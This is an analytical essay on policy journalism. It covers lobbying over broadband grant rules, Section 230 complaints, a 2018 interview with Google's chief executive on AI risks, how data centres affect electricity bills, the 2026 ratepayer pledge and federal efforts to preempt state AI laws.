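The internet providers relied on a clause in the infrastructure law that bars the government from regulating broadband rates, a clause they had lobbied for in 2021. Romm explained in Marketplace's *Internet providers like AT&T and Verizon lobby against lower broadband prices* (2024) that the government said it was not setting prices for everyone, only attaching a condition to grants, which companies could turn down.

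The companies' trade group, USTelecom, argued that price rules would deny the programme the flexibility it needed to succeed. Verizon said states needed "experienced providers" to build the networks. Both arguments have some merit where few companies want to build, because a state that sets the price too low may get no network. Most providers also offered cheap plans already, although speeds and eligibility rules varied widely.

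This is stronger evidence of influence than a spending total, because the officials changed particular rules after particular companies objected. It doesn't prove the lobbying alone changed their minds, since some may have decided the companies were right about the law, or that a lawsuit would delay their state by a year. Romm told Marketplace that the effect on the programme as a whole "still remains to be determined".

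He was right to leave that open. Virginia later had an unusually public disagreement with the federal agency in charge of the programme, known as BEAD, according to *Blueprints for BEAD* from Community Networks, a site that favours locally owned broadband. Under Trump, the agency went further than the companies had asked in the letters Romm described. It added a term that would bar states that took the money from enforcing their own laws on broadband rates, Community Networks later reported. California stood to receive roughly $1.4 billion but risked losing its net neutrality rules and $20 plans. The government was once again attaching a condition to a grant, this time to stop states from controlling prices.

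### Section 230 and two opposite complaints

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court decided that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason by shielding services from most liability for what their users post and protecting them when they remove material in good faith.

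If a diner posts a false and damaging review on Yelp, the restaurant can sue the diner but usually not Yelp. Yelp can also take the review down without becoming responsible for the ones it leaves up. The law does not require a service to be politically neutral. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and copyright.

Republicans have mostly complained that the companies remove too much content. At the July 2020 hearing, Jim Jordan of Ohio accused them of "censoring conservatives and trying to impact elections" and said there had to be consequences. The companies denied it, and at the hearing Zuckerberg presented Facebook as a defender of free expression against rising censorship abroad.

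Democrats have more often complained that the companies remove too little, and that their ranking software makes the harm worse by showing harmful posts to more people, which is called algorithmic amplification. A false claim might start in a group of 50 people and reach 50,000 because the software predicts that they will react to it. Critics argue that the company should answer for that spread, even though a user wrote the post.

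The usual reply is that any service with more posts than a person can read has to put them in some order. If companies were liable for ranking, they might bury or delete anything that could get them sued, including much lawful speech. That would increase the removals Republicans object to. The two parties could agree that Section 230 needed changing and still want changes that would cancel each other out.

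Trump tried to act without Congress. On 28 May 2020, two days after Twitter added fact-checking labels to his posts about postal voting, he signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to ask the FCC for rules that would narrow social media companies' legal protection when they remove posts. A president can't rewrite a statute by executive order, and the FCC, as an independent agency, was free to decline. It never adopted the rules, and Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

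In his lobbying and hearing stories from that year, Romm stated the complaint that platforms removed too little content as fact and the complaint that they removed too much as an allegation. In the lobbying story, he wrote that regulators were furious at "Facebook's failures" to crack down on dangerous content and viral misinformation. In the hearing story, he referred to "perceived political censorship" and immediately gave the industry's denial.

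A conservative reader could fairly object to the difference, but there is a case for it. Facebook had acknowledged that Russian operatives used its service to spread propaganda during the 2016 election, whereas political bias in removals was and still is much more contested. The difference also amounts to only a few words in two stories, one of them written with a colleague.

Opponents of app store regulation also made arguments about speech. In December 2022 Chamber of Progress, which counted Apple and Google among its corporate partners, ran a television advertisement against the Open App Markets Act. According to The Hill, the group warned that the bill would force companies to give "a soapbox to dangerous extremists". CCIA, another industry group, similarly argued in *Congress Considers Risky App Store Regulation Bill During Lame-Duck* (2022) that the bill would make it harder for app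 stores to act against hate speech and misinformation.

Supporters called this a red herring, but it was a shrewd argument to use on Democrats who already thought the companies removed too little content, and the bill needed their votes. House Republicans were about to take control of the chamber, and Jordan, who was in line to chair the Judiciary Committee, wanted to focus on censorship instead of antitrust.

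## AI policy: who bears the risk, who pays and who makes the rules

A search through December 2026 found only two stories mainly about AI with Romm's byline: an interview with Google's chief executive, published with two colleagues in the Post in December 2018, and a January 2026 story in The New York Times about electricity bills. There are probably more, since an economic policy correspondent can hardly avoid an investment boom of this size, but two articles seven years apart can't support much of a claim about how he covers AI. His public remarks on the subject amount to a few social media posts, which are too brief to show a position.

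### Google's chief executive on the dangers of AI

Sundar Pichai testified before the House Judiciary Committee on 11 December 2018 and spoke to the Post that afternoon. Romm, Harwell and Timberg (2018) published the interview the next day, and NDTV reprinted it. Pichai told them that worries about harmful uses of AI were "very legitimate".

Most of the dangers in the article come from people misusing the technology. The reporters compared Pichai's assessment with that of critics who feared invasive surveillance, deadly weapons and the spread of misinformation. They also mentioned lost jobs and reported that people had already used TensorFlow, the machine-learning software Google released to the public in 2015, to make lifelike fake videos for harassment and disinformation.

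The article also brings up loss of control in its fourth paragraph, where Pichai says the industry must make sure that AI with "agency of its own" does not harm humankind. The reporters then quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "far more dangerous than nukes". But neither remark explains how a system might come to act against its makers' wishes, and the article quotes no researcher who had studied the problem.

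Pichai's answer to all these dangers was self-regulation. He thought it was hard to regulate a technology in its early days and that companies should set their own limits, as Google had tried to do with the AI principles it published that June. He also said the industry could not just build something "and then fix it". The two positions are compatible only if companies hold back products they could profitably sell, and the reporters gave some reason to doubt that Google would. Google had worked on a Defense Department contract for AI that could label objects in images for military drones. It wrote its principles only after some employees had resigned over the work and it had said it would not renew the contract.

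Pichai compared the principles with the limits that biologists set in the early days of genetics research. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because the biologists' limits were soon tied to government funding. After leading biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Google could revise its own principles whenever it liked, and in February 2025 it removed the commitments not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms.

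### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

By 2026, technology companies were building enormous data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. In mid-January, The Times ran Romm's story about the household expense of AI under the headline "Trump and States Aim to Stop A.I. From Inflating Energy Bills". In the summary underneath, the paper attributed rising bills and consumer frustration to demand from data centres. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions the misuse or loss of control that Pichai had discussed.

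A new data centre can use as much power as a small city. Before it opens, the local utility may have to build transmission lines and substations. These can cost billions of dollars, which utilities have traditionally spread among all the customers in their region, according to another Times story, *As electric bills rise, Trump says tech companies should pay more* (Plumer, 2026). State regulators usually let the utility recover the money over many years, plus a profit.

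An invented example shows how much the method of sharing costs matters. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for one data centre and recovers $50 million a year from its ratepayers, the households and businesses that buy electricity. A million households use half the power, other businesses use 30% and the data centre uses 20%.

| Who pays for the new lines (illustrative) | Data centre's cost per year | Each household's cost per year |
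|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to use | $10 million | $25 |
| The data centre alone | $50 million | nothing |
| Everyone else, because the data centre never opens | nothing | $31.25 |

The last row is a real worry. Inside Climate News' *Few Details on Trump's Plan for Self-Powered Data Centers* explains that some utilities and grid operators are already upgrading high-voltage lines for data centres that may not come, which could leave ratepayers with the cost.

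The table leaves out the data centre's contribution to the cost of the existing grid, which reduces the share other customers pay. If the utility in the example already had fixed costs of $200 million a year, the data centre's 20% share would be $40 million. That equals what the other customers pay towards the new lines in the first row, so their bills would stay the same. If the fixed costs were higher, their bills would fall.

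The price of power itself can also rise. Grid operators hold auctions to buy capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when demand peaks, and every plant that wins gets the same price. Suppose a region needs 100 units and pays $100 for each, or $10,000 in all. A data centre then adds five units of demand, so the operator has to accept more expensive plants and the price rises to $150. The data centre pays the full market price for its five units, $750, but everyone else now pays $15,000 for the same 100 units, 50% more than before.

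### Whether data centres are to blame

Something similar has happened at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C. The firm that monitors its markets attributed $9 billion of higher power costs between 2024 and 2025 to data centres, according to Colorado Newline's *AI data centers are using more power*. The article calls this 174 percent of the increase, but a share can't exceed 100 percent. The monitor had found that capacity cost nearly three times what it would have without data centres.

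The evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is weaker for the country as a whole. Electricity rates did not rise much in the states where demand grew fastest over the past five years, according to federal data in E&amp;E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*. An Associated Press story on WFTV's site lists other causes of higher bills in some areas, including strained gas supplies and the expense of protecting power lines from storms and wildfires. Energy Secretary Chris Wright contends that data centres don't inflate bills at all, but consumer advocates and independent analysts dispute this, according to OPB's *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their* (2026).

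The Washington Post found that prices rose by 10% for households and 3% for commercial customers between 2022 and 2024, but fell by 2% for industrial customers, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2026). This suggests households did worst, though "commercial" covers corner shops as well as data centres, and the figures don't show what caused the difference.

So the summary on Romm's story was fair for the mid-Atlantic, but a picture caption with the story went too far in attributing "a nationwide spike" in electricity costs to data centre construction. Reporters seldom write their own captions. The Times had covered the subject before, in an August 2025 story that The San Juan Daily Star, a Puerto Rican newspaper, reprinted as *Big tech's AI data centers are driving up electricity bills for everyone* (2025). The caption in the reprint was more careful, stating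 only that rates "could rise sharply".

Most forecasts suggest that data centres will put more pressure on power prices than they have so far. Spotlight PA (2026) reported a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that wholesale power prices could rise by up to 50% as data centres' demand doubles over five years. An energy adviser quoted by E&E News thought data centres had not caused the current tension over rates but would "absolutely" amplify it.

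### The January agreement

In the week of Romm's story, Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed a statement of principles with the governors of all 13 states in PJM's region. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* lists three aims, which are to connect new power plants faster, make data centres cover their share of the cost of new supply, and slow the rise in auction prices. The signatories wanted PJM to hold an emergency auction for new supply by September 2026. They also wanted to keep a cap on capacity prices that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had won from PJM in a legal settlement a year earlier, according to Spotlight PA.

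A cap protects households immediately, but high prices also give companies a reason to build power plants. If the cap stays for long and nothing else pays for new supply, the region could have cheaper capacity but not enough of it. The emergency auction was meant to address that risk. Grid experts gave the two proposals measured praise.

The politics were unusual, since Democratic governors and a Republican administration signed the same document. The headline on Romm's story described a common aim, which is accurate in that neither party wanted higher electricity bills. But governors, lawmakers and technology executives did not agree on how much the companies should pay, as Ivan Penn and Karen Weise reported in The Times around the same time.

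### The ratepayer pledge

Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" in his State of the Union address in February 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it at the White House on 4 March. They promised to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that serve their data centres, according to Missoula Current. Keeping that promise in full would deal with both problems in the examples above, because new plants would arrive along with the new demand.

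On 23 July Trump announced that the number of signatories had grown to more than 200, including governors, utilities and data centre developers. The pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism (Worland, 2026, *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI*). All 23 governors who signed were Republicans, according to Fortune (2026).

Grist reported that consumer and environmental advocates called the agreement "meaningless" and "unenforceable". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had dismissed it in advance as "a handshake agreement with Big Tech". Trade groups and the companies answered that they wanted to pay. Google's head of energy market innovation told utility regulators that the company "absolutely" wanted to cover its fair share.

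Both sides may be right, because a company can sincerely want to pay its fair share and still conclude that its share is small. A new transmission line usually serves many customers, so somebody has to decide how much of the need for it comes from a data centre. Plumer reported that the contracts between data centres and utilities are typically confidential, which would make it hard for the public to check how costs are divided. He also noted that smaller developers often build the data centres and negotiate for the power, and that it was unclear whether a technology company's promise covered them. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told him that making the companies pay the full cost of infrastructure would have a significant effect, but that "it gets complicated in practice".

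Facebook's 2011 privacy promise to the FTC was also poorly enforced, but it was part of an order that carried fines. The nearest equivalent for electricity is a large-load tariff, a set of prices and conditions that a utility applies to very big customers. It might require a data centre to pay for a minimum amount of power for ten years, even if it uses less. Once a state regulator approves the tariff, the customer has to pay. At least 65 such tariffs were in force or under consideration in 34 states by December 2025, according to Duke University.

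States have also gone beyond tariffs. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centres' energy costs on to other customers. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, ordered a one-year ban on building large data centres. These measures apply to companies whether or not they signed the pledge.

Taxpayers also bear some of the risk. The Energy Department announced in February that it would lend $26.5 billion to Georgia Power and Alabama Power for gas plants, batteries, nuclear upgrades and transmission lines. If the utilities can't repay, the federal government bears a loss. The loan should save the two utilities about $300 million a year in borrowing costs and help Georgia Power freeze its rates for three years.

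### Whether states may regulate AI

States have also moved to regulate AI itself. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar provisions. No story found about the federal effort to stop such laws carries Romm's byline. Cecilia Kang has covered AI regulation for The Times.

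That effort depends on preemption, the constitutional principle that a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a national one. But in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting a national rule. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain.

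On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored the app store bill, proposed the removal after negotiating a five-year compromise. She worried that the moratorium would block laws that protect children and musicians, including a Tennessee law against imitating a singer's voice. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

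Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly train a different model for each state, and that 50 sets of rules would burden a start-up more than Google. They also worry about slowing American companies in a race with China. Opponents, who included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, objected mainly that Congress would cancel state protections without offering any of its own. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the federal rule would be. Someone who wants strict safety requirements could reasonably support replacing state laws with a national one but oppose cancelling them without a replacement.

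AI companies and investors have spent a lot of money on the question. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, opposed the ten-year moratorium and later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The purpose of spending aimed at a particular legislator is much easier to see than the purpose of the spending in the lobbying reports Romm added up in 2020.

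Trump tried again on 11 December 2025, this time without Congress. He signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining money from the broadband programme that Romm had covered in 2024.

An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. One of its arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The funding condition has a different weakness. Congress controls federal spending and had just refused to attach a similar condition. Even so, a state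 that expects to win in court may give way if it needs the money soon.

The order also called for a draft federal law to preempt state rules, with exceptions that included child safety and data centre infrastructure. Trump wanted states to stop regulating AI models but to keep dealing with data centres, which fits what his administration did a month later, when it needed governors' help with electricity prices.

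Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states, so their AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the states back down. Meanwhile the administration has been considering its own rules. By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to work out possible guardrails for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).
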